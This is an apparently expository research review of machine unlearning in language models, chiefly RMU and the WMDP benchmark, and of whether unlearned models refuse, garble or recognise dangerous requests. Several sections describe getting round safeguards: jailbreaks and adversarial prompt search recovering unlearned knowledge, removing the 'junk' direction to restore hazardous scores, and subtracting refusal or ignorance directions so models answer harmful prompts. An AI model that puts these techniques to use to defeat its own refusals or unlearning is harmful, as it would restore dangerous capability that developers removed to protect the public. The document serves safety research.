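# How models with hazardous knowledge unlearned respond to dangerous requests

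## What unlearning is and what counts as recognizing a dangerous request

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, because a company asked to delete someone's data would rather adjust its model than train a new one from scratch. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. When a model trained this way receives a dangerous request, it might refuse, say it doesn't know, make something up or produce garbled text, and it might or might not still recognize that the request is dangerous.

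### Removing knowledge from a trained model

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation, which the next layer uses as input. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that govern these computations. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to change some part of its behavior.

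Chat models learn to refuse through fine-tuning, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a refusing model still holds the knowledge. Anyone who gets around the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt built for that purpose, gets the answer. A model that had really lost the knowledge couldn't give the answer even when jailbroken. They mainly had in mind companies that keep their weights private and can unlearn just before deploying a model.

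To unlearn something, a developer collects a forget set, texts that carry the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, texts on which behavior should stay as it was. A common recipe, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, set out, then adjusts the weights to make a sum of two terms small:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The retain term grows when the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the term's weight. Methods differ in the forget term. Some lower the probability of the text in the forget set. Others scramble the activations that hazardous text produces, as does RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced. Still others train the model to reply "I don't know". Only this last group specifies what the model should say in place of the lost answer.

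Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning much more strictly. They would reserve the word for a procedure that produces a model with the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch on all the training data except the forget set (the data to be forgotten), or a distribution within some stated distance of it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the retrained model as the target. Hardly any work on hazardous knowledge meets this standard, and Yoon and colleagues call what that work measures "capability suppression". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related distinction between removing the influence of data on a model's weights and suppressing information in its outputs.

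The looser usage has persisted, but the strict definition is still useful for judging replies. A model retrained without a few thousand virology papers would still write fluent English rather than gibberish, and it could still be trained to refuse requests.

### The WMDP questions

Most of the experiments measure forgetting with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It is a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants based the questions on threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to complete. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous material. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team removed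 those that experts flagged as sensitive.

The public questions are stand-ins for more sensitive knowledge. Li and colleagues also had 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy, though it comes from one model and one subject. Li and colleagues offered the chemistry questions only for measuring knowledge, because they doubted that unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to general ability.

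Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B got 63.7% of the biology questions and 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions right; GPT-4, then among the strongest models, got 82.2% and 55.3%. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%. When a score falls from the sixties to somewhere near 25%, researchers read the fall as forgetting, since the model now does about as well as someone ticking boxes at random. (A score far below 25% would be a bad sign. To avoid the right answer consistently, a model has to have some way of picking it out.)

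To score a model on WMDP, the testing program gives it a multiple-choice question and records whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely as the next token. The model doesn't write a reply. Even if its most likely next token were the first word of an apology, the program would compare only the four letters. WMDP accuracy therefore shows which option a model ranks first but not how it replies in words, so a model that politely declines and one that prints nonsense could both score 26%.

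Li and colleagues saw part of this problem. They noted that an unlearned model might keep the knowledge "but refuse to answer", and they also looked for leftover knowledge in its activations. Gu and colleagues pointed out that low accuracy on the multiple-choice questions does not show that a model will admit ignorance when asked an open question.

### Five kinds of reply

Suppose a developer has tried to remove all of a model's knowledge of the Pellin, a fictional padlock that opens without a key if you press the shackle down and turn the dial past zero. A user writes that he wants to get into his neighbor's shed while she is away, and asks how to open her Pellin without the key.

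| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help you get into someone else's shed." |
| Statement of ignorance | "I don't know how Pellin padlocks work." |
| Fabricated answer | "Warm it with a hair dryer until the pin drops." |
| Degenerate output | "lock the the of lock lock , the" |
| Correct answer | "Press the shackle down and turn the dial past zero." |

A refusal and a statement of ignorance are easy to confuse, because the user gets no answer in either case. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how models decline to answer, sorts the grounds for declining into the query itself, the model's own knowledge and human values. A refusal rests on values, so a model can refuse a question even when it knows the answer. A model that says it doesn't know may not have recognized any danger in the request, since it could say the same about a harmless question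 it couldn't answer.

Abstention and refusal also differ inside models, though they are not independent. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable questions in each of three datasets, then extracted what the three differences had in common. When they added this shared direction to Llama 3.1's activations and asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the model denied that any record of such a person existed. When they instead added a direction taken from harmful requests, at the same strength, the model replied "I can't provide information on that."

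Subtracting the ignorance direction unexpectedly led the three main models to answer between 72% and 100% of harmful prompts instead of refusing them. None of these models had undergone unlearning, but the result gives reason to expect that training aimed at what a model claims not to know could also disturb its refusals.

Papers differ in what they count as a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts any reply that contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". By that rule "I'm sorry, I don't know" is a refusal, while gibberish is counted as a non-refusal, as is a full, correct answer (the paper adds a separate score for harmful content). Gu and colleagues report a rejection rate that combines refusals with statements of uncertainty. Lim and colleagues filter out invalid text so that it isn't mistaken for a broken refusal. Two papers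 may therefore report the same refusal rate for models that behave very differently. Unlearned models often produce broken text, so the choice of rule can determine the result.

### Three senses of recognition

An unlearned model's ability to recognize danger may matter even if the model can't help with a dangerous request. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that removing dual-use knowledge, which helps both defenders and attackers, can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws in detail might fail to notice one. The paper argues for this claim but does not test it experimentally. Testing it requires a definition of "notice", and researchers have measured at least three different things.

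One is an internal difference. Dangerous and harmless requests produce different activations, so a researcher who can see the activations can tell the requests apart whatever the model writes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which studied ordinary chat models that had not undergone unlearning, reports a direction in the activations that tracks harmfulness and is distinct from the one that drives refusal. With some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal collapsed while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. In a more extreme hypothetical case, only the internal difference would remain. The model's activations would separate the burglar's request from the locked-out owner's, but it would answer both with nonsense, and would do the same when asked whether either request is dangerous.

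Recognition can also mean correctly judging whether a request is harmful when asked outright, for instance by adding "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the request. Models that judge correctly often still don't refuse. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), models correctly identified a harm but gave guidance anyway in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) scored understanding and refusal separately for ten models acting as assistants in smart glasses, and found that models often understood a request and then helped. A model counted as understanding only if it identified what the user meant to do and gave a largely correct account of who would be hurt, how, and with what result.

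In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) separated refusal from moral judgment by removing the refusal direction from the open model OLMo-3. The model's refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while its moral judgment score barely changed (0.73 versus 0.75). The separation is clear enough, although the starting refusal rate was low and judging right and wrong is not quite the same task as judging whether a request is dangerous.

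A verdict can also be correct with nothing behind it. A model that answers "yes, harmful" to everything will be right about every burglar.

The remaining sense is refusal itself, which most safety tests count and which may be the least informative. A model that declines every message containing the word "Pellin" will refuse both the burglar and the owner. It may have no internal signal that distinguishes them, and it may be unable to say correctly which request is dangerous. Something similar happens in real models. In the experiments of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pushing a model's activations along the refusal direction made it refuse harmless instructions, but it generally still answered "No" when asked whether those instructions could cause harm.

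Comparing a dangerous request with a harmless one on the same subject resolves most of these ambiguities. Hazard recognition means distinguishing between the two, whether or not the reply shows it. If a model's activations differ between virology and cookery, that shows only that the model recognizes the topic. A test of hazard recognition has to keep the topic the same, for example by comparing a burglar's message with an owner's message about the same padlock.

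### Exam questions and dangerous requests

The message about the neighbor's shed is a dangerous request because it states a harmful aim. "Which part of a Pellin holds the shackle in place?", followed by four options, is an exam question on a hazardous subject. WMDP consists of exam questions like this one. A student or a security engineer might ask many of them, and an ordinary chat model has little reason to refuse.

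To test whether a jailbreak could recover unlearned knowledge from Yi-34B, a mid-sized open model, Li and colleagues needed prompts that the original model would refuse. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP, removed the answer options, and reworded each so that the original model refused it. Two prompts are very few, but the need to reword them suggests that the refusals depended on how the request was worded, not only on its subject.

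Most experiments on unlearned models use exam questions, but many of the conclusions people draw from them are about dangerous requests. This inference is less reliable than it looks, because an exam question may not be dangerous, and a model that doesn't refuse it hasn't necessarily failed to recognize a danger. The forget sets that Li and colleagues assembled consist of biology papers and passages from GitHub, the code-sharing site, so the training also includes no requests for help with an attack. How a model responds to such requests afterwards depends on how far the effect of training on the documents carries over to them.

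Whether a model recognizes a dangerous request also depends on whether the request reveals the harmful intent. A reader who has never heard of a Pellin padlock can tell that a man who wants to get into his neighbor's shed while she is away has bad intentions, and a model stripped of all padlock knowledge might be able to tell too. If he asks only about the dial, recognizing the danger takes some knowledge of what the dial does. The blind spots Barez and colleagues describe would be most likely to appear with requests of this kind.

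## The 2024 RMU models: gibberish where an answer or refusal would be

Li and colleagues designed RMU to make a model worse at answering questions on hazardous subjects, but left open what it would write instead. They applied it to three open chat models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. These are far behind current models but still useful for seeing what happens when a developer scrambles a model's activations without specifying a reply. Researchers recorded what the Zephyr and Yi versions wrote in only a few cases, and it was mostly broken text.

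### How RMU changes a model

Training starts with two copies of the model, one that stays frozen as a reference and one that training changes. The developer picks a layer, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of an activation, and scales the resulting vector to length one. This vector, u, stays the same throughout training. The developer chooses a number c, which sets how large the scrambled activations should become.

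The forget loss takes each token t in a hazardous text, measures the squared distance between the token's activation h(t) at the chosen layer and the target c · u, and averages over the tokens:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c · u‖²

Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. A token in a virology paper has the activation (1, 0, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and c is 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B. The target, cu, is then (3.9, 5.2, 0). The activation differs from the target by −2.9, −5.2 and 2, and the loss for this token is the sum of the squares of these differences, 39.45. Training changes the weights to move the activation toward the target. At the halfway point, (2.45, 2.6, 1), the loss is about 9.86.

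Another token in the same paper might start at (0, 1, 3). Its target is also (3.9, 5.2, 0), because the target doesn't depend on the token. If the loss reached zero, the two tokens would have identical activations at this layer, so nothing there would distinguish them. The shared activation would also be unusually long, with a length of 6.5 compared with about 2.2 for the first token's original activation. RMU pushes the activations for every kind of hazardous text along one fixed direction, the junk direction.

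On its own, the forget loss would allow training to wreck the whole model. The retain loss prevents this by penalizing any change on harmless text, where h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activation:

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The full loss is the weighted sum from the general recipe, with the weight now written α:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200. If training shifted one entry of a harmless token's activation by 0.1, the squared distance would be 0.01 and the penalty 12, almost a third of the hazardous token's starting loss. Training therefore favors weights that change activations a lot on hazardous text and very little on other text.

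The harmless text came from Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. They suspected that the model would relearn some of the unlearned material from closely related texts.

RMU changes only a small part of the model. Li and colleagues computed the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and at layer 15 of Yi-34B. In that layer and the two before it, they updated only the blocks they assumed store knowledge. To remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, they alternated between the two forget sets. They tried between 150 and 500 training batches, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training.

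Both terms of the RMU loss compare activations at one layer, and neither depends on the words the model outputs, so the loss is the same whether the model refuses with an apology, admits ignorance or prints a row of commas. The reply is whatever the unchanged later layers produce from an activation unlike those they normally receive.

In their first release of the method, Li and colleagues steered activations on hazardous text toward a "novice-like direction", as if to make the model resemble someone who doesn't know the subject. They later found that the method worked because it made the activations longer, and that the particular direction contributed little. They replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same length and got the same performance. After this change, nothing in the method represented how a person without the knowledge might respond.

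### Scores before and after

RMU worked well by the measures Li and colleagues chose. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, and the table lists its virology and computer security sections separately.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
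|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Random guessing scores 25% on the WMDP biology questions, so Zephyr-7B lost more than four fifths of its advantage over guessing, while its MMLU score fell by one point. Three older methods did much worse on the same model, each leaving the biology score at 43.8 or higher and lowering the MMLU score by at least 6.9 points.

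Li and colleagues also checked whether the answers were still present in the activations. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the right option from the activations, using half of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially. But they conceded that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers, and fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set did restore the score.

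The losses in virology and computer security matter more for how these models respond to requests. The MMLU virology questions are introductory and harmless, yet Zephyr-7B ended up closer to chance on them than on the hazardous biology questions. Its college biology score fell only from 68.1 to 63.2. RMU seems to have removed virology knowledge largely regardless of whether it was dangerous. Li and colleagues attributed this to the Wikipedia retain set, which gives training no information about which virology knowledge to keep.

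None of these scores would reveal gibberish, because WMDP and MMLU score only the model's choice among four answer letters. Li and colleagues also used one test of written replies, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations, and Zephyr-7B's grade fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. But MT-Bench tests general conversation, so a model that writes well about everything except viruses and malware could keep its grade.

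### Two requests that the original model refused

The original paper makes only one direct comparison between an RMU model and a model that refuses. The original Yi-34B declined two reworded WMDP prompts, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, with an apology. The unlearned Yi-34B responded to both with gibberish. For the biology prompt, it repeated the word "more", broken up by single letters, and for the cybersecurity prompt, it wrote little besides capital letters and punctuation.

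Li and colleagues saw this gibberish during an adversarial test, in which a program searched for text to add to the prompt that would make the model answer. The original model answered within 50 steps, while the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

The gibberish gave the attacker nothing useful, which is good news for anyone worried about misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the unlearned model refuses. The original model refused the plain prompts, whereas the gibberish that Li and colleagues printed came from prompts with the program's text attached. That text was itself nonsense, and the program had chosen it to make the model start an answer, which works against any tendency to refuse. If the unlearned model would have refused the plain prompts with an apology, this test could easily have missed it.

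Even under ideal conditions, two prompts would prove little, because an unlearned model that refused half of all such requests would still refuse neither of the two a quarter of the time. The comparison also involves only one model. It shows that RMU can, at least under attack, make a model respond with meaningless text to a request it once clearly refused, but not how often this happens.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of written replies in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. They were developing a rival method and wanted unlearned models to stay fluent. They gave models the WMDP questions, let them write up to 500 tokens, and used a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, to measure the text's perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the separate model has for each next token, so garbled text usually scores high. The original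 Zephyr-7B's replies scored 6.0 and the RMU version's scored 24.8.

In the same test on two versions of Llama-3-8B, perplexity fell after RMU instead of rising, from 9.1 to 4.1 in the base model and from 3.6 to 3.0 in the chat model. This may be because RMU didn't work very well on these models. Their biology scores were still 49.4 and 46.2, so each kept about half of its advantage over guessing. Some degenerate output also has low perplexity, because text that repeats one word is easy to predict. The Llama results are therefore hard to interpret without reading the replies, but the Zephyr result is reasonable evidence of broken text across many questions.

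WMDP consists of exam questions, so Gandikota and colleagues mainly measured what replaced the original model's answers. In these early tests, only the two Yi-34B prompts provide evidence of what replaces a refusal.

### A harmless question about bacteria

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B more informally, by chatting with it. The model handled harmless subjects without trouble. Then they asked, "What should I do to protect myself from bacteria?"

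The reply began with sensible advice to wash your hands for at least 20 seconds, especially before eating. Soon it recommended a "hand sananitizer". The next list item was about parts of a journey being allowed to walk away, and after that the reply broke down into numbers and the word "fixed". Replies to questions about viruses or pathogens deteriorated in a similar way.

Łucki and colleagues concluded that certain keywords trigger the breakdown and that the model can't tell malicious intentions from benevolent ones. Their observations support the first conclusion well. The second is less certain, because the model might process the two kinds of request differently and still garble its replies to both. The observations also come from casual conversations with one model, and Łucki and colleagues printed only one exchange in full.

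They suggested that a mildly hazardous word in the question leads to a reply with more such words, each of which adds more distortion, and that the model then has to continue from its own errors. This would explain why the advice starts well and gets worse, but it was a hypothesis they did not test separately.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) supports the point about keywords with a controlled experiment. The researchers replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget set. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so a model that knew the answer should still have been able to choose it. They reported an accuracy reduction rate of 19.0 for RMU relative to the original model.

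Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when a particular word appears, though no one planted this one on purpose. RMU training links the forget set's vocabulary to the scrambled activations, so those words trigger the scrambling wherever they appear. They say the resulting text may be nonsense or coherent but wrong. Their experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it shows that a stray word disturbs the model's choice of answer but doesn't show what the model would write.

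RMU was not unusually fragile in this respect. Methods that lower the probability of the forget set's text, or train the model to prefer "I don't know", had an average reduction rate of 43.3. Adding a little random noise to the retain-set activations during training recovered about a third of the accuracy RMU had lost.

Łucki and colleagues also traced where in a prompt the distortion begins. They took a multiple-choice question about microbes and measured the cosine similarity between its tokens' activations, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 7, the last layer that RMU had changed, the first 22 tokens looked ordinary. From the next token onward ("vir", the beginning of "virulence"), all activations except those of some formatting tokens near the end pointed in almost the same direction, with similarities above 0.8. The original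 model showed no such jump in similarity.

A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, which is why the start of the prompt was unaffected. The reply comes after everything the user has written, so a mention of the forgotten topic anywhere in the prompt can distort the reply's activations. Suppose an RMU model were trained to forget the Pellin padlock. In the burglar's message, the words about a neighbor's shed could come before the padlock's name and have normal activations. Any refusal would have to come after the name, where the activations are distorted. Even if the model still had some tendency to apologize, it would have to produce the apology from the same kind of distorted activations that turned advice about soap into nonsense.

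This is an inference from one prompt, and the bacteria conversation shows that the effect can be partial. The question already contained the word "bacteria", yet the model wrote a couple of good sentences before its reply became incoherent. A stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" is much shorter, so the model might be able to complete one when the question contains only a weakly hazardous word, if it still has any tendency to refuse.

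### Why distorted activations produce wrong or meaningless text

Some of the researchers who ran the "SARS-CoV-2" experiment had already tried to explain mathematically why RMU ruins a model's replies. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues argue that steering the activations toward a random vector makes the model less confident about each token it generates, and that low confidence leads to wrong or nonsensical text.

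Their argument splits the model at the chosen layer. The layers up to that point produce an activation h. The remaining layers, written g, transform h, and a final matrix W turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores for the next token are therefore W · g(h), and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

They then assume that unlearning has worked nearly perfectly, so that every token in a hazardous text has the activation c · u + ε, where ε is a small random error. Because ε is small, the effect of the later layers is close to linear, and the scores become approximately

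W · g(c · u) + W · J · ε

where J describes how strongly the output of the later layers changes when their input moves slightly away from c · u. The left-hand part is identical for every hazardous prompt, since c and u never change. Only the part with ε varies, and by assumption it is noise. A question about one virus and a question about another would give the same average scores, so the model would no longer be choosing its words on the basis of what the user asked.

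That seems to explain well why the correct answer disappears, but it is less clear that the model's confidence would be low. If the fixed average around which the scores randomly vary heavily favors one token, the model would confidently repeat that token. Yi-34B's endless "more" looks at least as much like this as like a series of random choices. The error ε may also not be pure noise, because it is the difference between tokens that remains after training and could carry some information about the prompt.

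To test the argument, Dang and colleagues gave 3,260 WMDP questions to the original Zephyr-7B and to versions unlearned with different values of c. They had each model generate 30 tokens per question and recorded the highest score at every step. The RMU models' top scores were lower overall and more tightly bunched than the original's.

The result fits the theory, but the top score is an imperfect measure of confidence. A token's probability depends on how far its score lies above the others. Scores of 10, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 5, −3 and −4, even though the top score is half as large in the second set. Lower top scores therefore suggest lower confidence, but comparing the probabilities themselves would have been more convincing.

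Their other experiments support the idea that the size of the activations matters. A larger c made accuracy on WMDP drop faster but also lowered accuracy on MMLU. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU was effective at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B and ineffective at later ones, where activations on hazardous text were already longer than 6.5. They fixed this with a variant called Adaptive RMU, which makes the target several times as long as the original activation. Applied at layer 7, the variant lowered the biology score to 23.7, compared with 28.8 for their own run of standard RMU, but it also scored about two points lower than standard RMU on MMLU.

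Gandikota and colleagues found that in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the length of the activations on hazardous text stayed abnormal all the way through the model. Their own method also disturbed the early layers, but the lengths returned to normal by the middle layers. That model's replies had a perplexity of 10.9, well below RMU's 24.8. The researchers suspect that the lasting disturbance damages RMU's fluency, but the comparison can't confirm this because the two methods differ in many other ways.

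### Ranking "I don't know" first

An RMU model can favor a statement of ignorance when it ranks given answers instead of writing its own. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions and recorded which option each model rated most probable. The original model chose the new option on 12.4% of questions, and the RMU model chose it on 62.5%. The RMU model's other choices were spread almost evenly over the four original options, at 8.6% to 10.0% each.

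The model may have favored the fifth option because it knows it has forgotten something, or only because that option is a common English sentence with no technical terms. The experiment ranked the options by the probability of their wording, and RMU training makes the vocabulary of hazardous biology less probable after a hazardous question, so an everyday sentence could rank first because its probability fell less. The experiment had no harmless control sentence, such as a remark about the weather, to separate these explanations.

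Ranking a sentence highest among five also doesn't mean a model would write it, because a model writing freely chooses each token from its entire vocabulary. The same experiment included a model unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget set's text. That model ranked "Sorry, I don't know the answer" first 94.2% of the time, but it frequently produced gibberish when it wrote its own replies to WMDP questions.

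## What produces the gibberish inside an RMU model

The immediate cause of the gibberish is a large vector that an RMU model adds to its own activations on hazardous subjects. The later layers can't turn the result into sensible language. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) reported this in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, after a few days' work on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity. When they removed the vector, the model wrote coherently and regained much of its lost score. Ordinary text doesn't trigger the disruption, so something in the model must distinguish between texts, though not necessarily by how dangerous they are.

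### A jump in size at layer 8

Arditi and Chughtai ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models' activations were nearly the same through the early layers but diverged at the start of layer 8, where the RMU model's activation vectors became much longer. This is where one would expect the change, because the input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where Li and colleagues had applied the loss.

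They concluded that, roughly, the RMU model adds a large random vector before layer 8 when the context is hazardous and adds nothing otherwise. They called this vector "junk".

The mathematics of the forget loss helps explain why training would arrive at this rule. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the loss into two parts. In the notation used earlier, with h̄ for the average activation over all hazardous tokens, the split is

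average of ‖h(t) − c · u‖² = ‖h̄ − c · u‖² + average of ‖h(t) − h̄‖²

The loss is the squared distance from the average activation to the target, plus the spread of the tokens' activations around their average. In the earlier example, the two tokens have activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3), and the target is (3.9, 5.2, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 2.5), so the squared distance is 39.9 and the spread is 0.75. Training could eliminate 98% of the loss by adding the same vector, (3.4, 4.7, −2.5), to both activations, without changing the difference between them.

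*Forget What Comes Next* describes RMU as going further and collapsing all hazardous text to a single point. The numbers in the example are invented, and the spread could matter more in a real model. But the shortcut is available whenever the target is far from the average activation, and a model that uses it still has most of its original information, hidden by the junk.

### Removing the junk direction

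To estimate the junk direction, Arditi and Chughtai averaged each model's activations over a set of hazardous prompts and subtracted the original model's average from the RMU model's. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity. Then they ran the RMU model again while removing whatever part of its activations lay along either direction. For a single direction r, scaled to length one, the removal is

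h′ = h − (h · r) r

In the invented example, the shift turns the first token's activation from (1, 0, 2) into (4.4, 4.7, −0.5). Removing the activation's component along the direction of the shift leaves about (1.14, 0.19, 1.90), close to the original. The removal is the same for every prompt, so it can't supply the answer to any particular question. If the model answers better afterwards, the knowledge was still in its weights.

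The model became coherent after the removal. Before, it had responded to a question about drug resistance in influenza with the word "The" and a string of blank lines. Afterwards, it falsely replied in a fluent sentence that no such case was known, whereas the original model had given a specific answer. The repaired model neither refused nor admitted ignorance, but the original hadn't refused this question either, so there was no refusal to restore.

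On WMDP, removing the junk recovered about 71% of the score lost to RMU in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is less reliable because it represents a gain of only about seven percentage points, out of the roughly 16 that Zephyr-7B had lost.

Arditi and Chughtai therefore divided RMU's effect into "shallow unlearning", which disappears when the junk is removed, and "deep unlearning", the loss that remains. They guessed that deep unlearning occurs because neurons in the blocks that RMU changes lose their useful contributions. A neuron's input weights determine when it becomes active, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the activation. RMU's code changes only the output weights, so a neuron that used to contribute something useful on virology text would still become active, but would contribute junk instead. Removing the junk would not restore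 the useful contribution. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

Later results make the deep part look smaller, at least on multiple-choice questions. Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer of the same model and removed each one at its own layer. The model then scored 64.7% in biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 54.2% when a single direction was removed throughout. In cybersecurity, with the questions in chat format, it scored 41.9%, compared with 41.8% for the original model. For biology, removing the directions at just the three layers that RMU had changed was enough.

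Removing the junk restored the whole score, which should not have happened if the repurposed neurons had lost something essential. More likely, much of what Arditi and Chughtai called deep was junk that removing a single direction had left in place. Picking the right letter on a multiple-choice test is easier than writing a correct answer, though, so written replies could still show some damage even at a full score.

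### The same experiment on Gemma-2-2B

In *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, an account of an undergraduate thesis, Nguyen Le (2026) repeated the removal on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with no chat training. Its RMU version produced a different kind of broken text from Zephyr's. When asked to compare two groups of bacterial strains, it wrote in correct English that one was more virulent, then less virulent, then more virulent again.

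Le extracted junk directions from 600 WMDP questions, half on biology and half on cybersecurity, holding back a fifth of the questions to choose among the candidate directions. Le chose the average of a biology direction and a cybersecurity direction. As controls, Le also removed a random direction and one extracted from general collections of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly.

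| Version of Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 |
| RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| RMU, shared junk direction removed | 50.6 | 32.2 |
| RMU, random direction removed | 25.2 | 26.7 |
| RMU, direction from general harmful requests removed | 34.5 | 28.9 |

The thesis reports recovering 74.2% of the gap in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity (the scores in its tables give about 75% and 66%). The biology result is strong because the gain is 25 points and removing a random direction produced no gain. In cybersecurity, the original model scored only ten points above guessing, and the whole gap is eight points.

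One step in choosing the direction was weaker. To score how junk-like a reply was, Le had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model, label 2,000 of Gemma's replies, then trained a linear probe to predict the labels from activations. Half of the prompts were ordinary instructions, yet about 80% of the replies were labeled junk. Le attributes this to the small model's failure on many questions, which means the label mixed gibberish with plain inability to answer. This could have led to a poor choice of direction, but it can't have inflated the WMDP scores, which don't use the labels.

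Le also found that the biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, and took this as a sign of one shared mechanism. The way RMU draws its target may explain most of the similarity. Every entry of u is a random number between 0 and 1. The product of two such numbers averages 1/4 and the square of one averages 1/3, so even two independently drawn targets would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If Le drew the targets in the usual way, the directions would have been similar whether or not they shared a mechanism.

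The thesis claims that the model builds the junk direction from features it learned in its original training about the subject it is supposed to forget. To test this, Le used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, each with a label describing the text that activates it. Le calculated which small changes to the activations at layer 5 would most increase the junk a few layers later, then looked for features that pointed in the same direction as those changes. In the original model, these features were unrelated to the subject, such as one for memory management in C++. In the RMU model, they included "words related to infectious diseases" and "terms related to medical imaging".

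This is suggestive, but it shows only that the features and the junk are aligned. Le did not switch off the infectious-disease feature to see whether the junk stopped. Le removed only one feature, a medical one that remained prominent after the junk direction was gone. Removing it raised the biology score by 1.1 points and the cybersecurity score by 1.5. Changes that small could be due to chance, and removing a medical feature should not have helped more with cybersecurity than with biology.

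RMU's design gives a better reason to believe the claim. RMU doesn't change the layers before the edited ones, and in the code that Arditi and Chughtai examined, it doesn't change the input weights of the edited neurons either. These neurons must therefore detect that a text is about viruses largely through what the model learned before unlearning.

### What sets off the junk

Zephyr-7B kept nearly all of its general score while its biology score fell sharply, so the model must add a lot of junk on some texts and hardly any on others. Let a(x) be the amount of junk it adds on a text x. If a(x) is large on the forget set and close to zero elsewhere, anyone who could read a(x) could use it to sort texts into the two groups. An RMU model therefore contains a detector for forget-set text.

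It is hard to tell what the model detects when it produces gibberish. The forget set is more dangerous than the Wikipedia articles, but it also differs in subject, vocabulary and style, and the loss is the same whichever difference the model relies on. Neither set contains user requests, so training also gives the model no examples of good or bad intent to tell apart.

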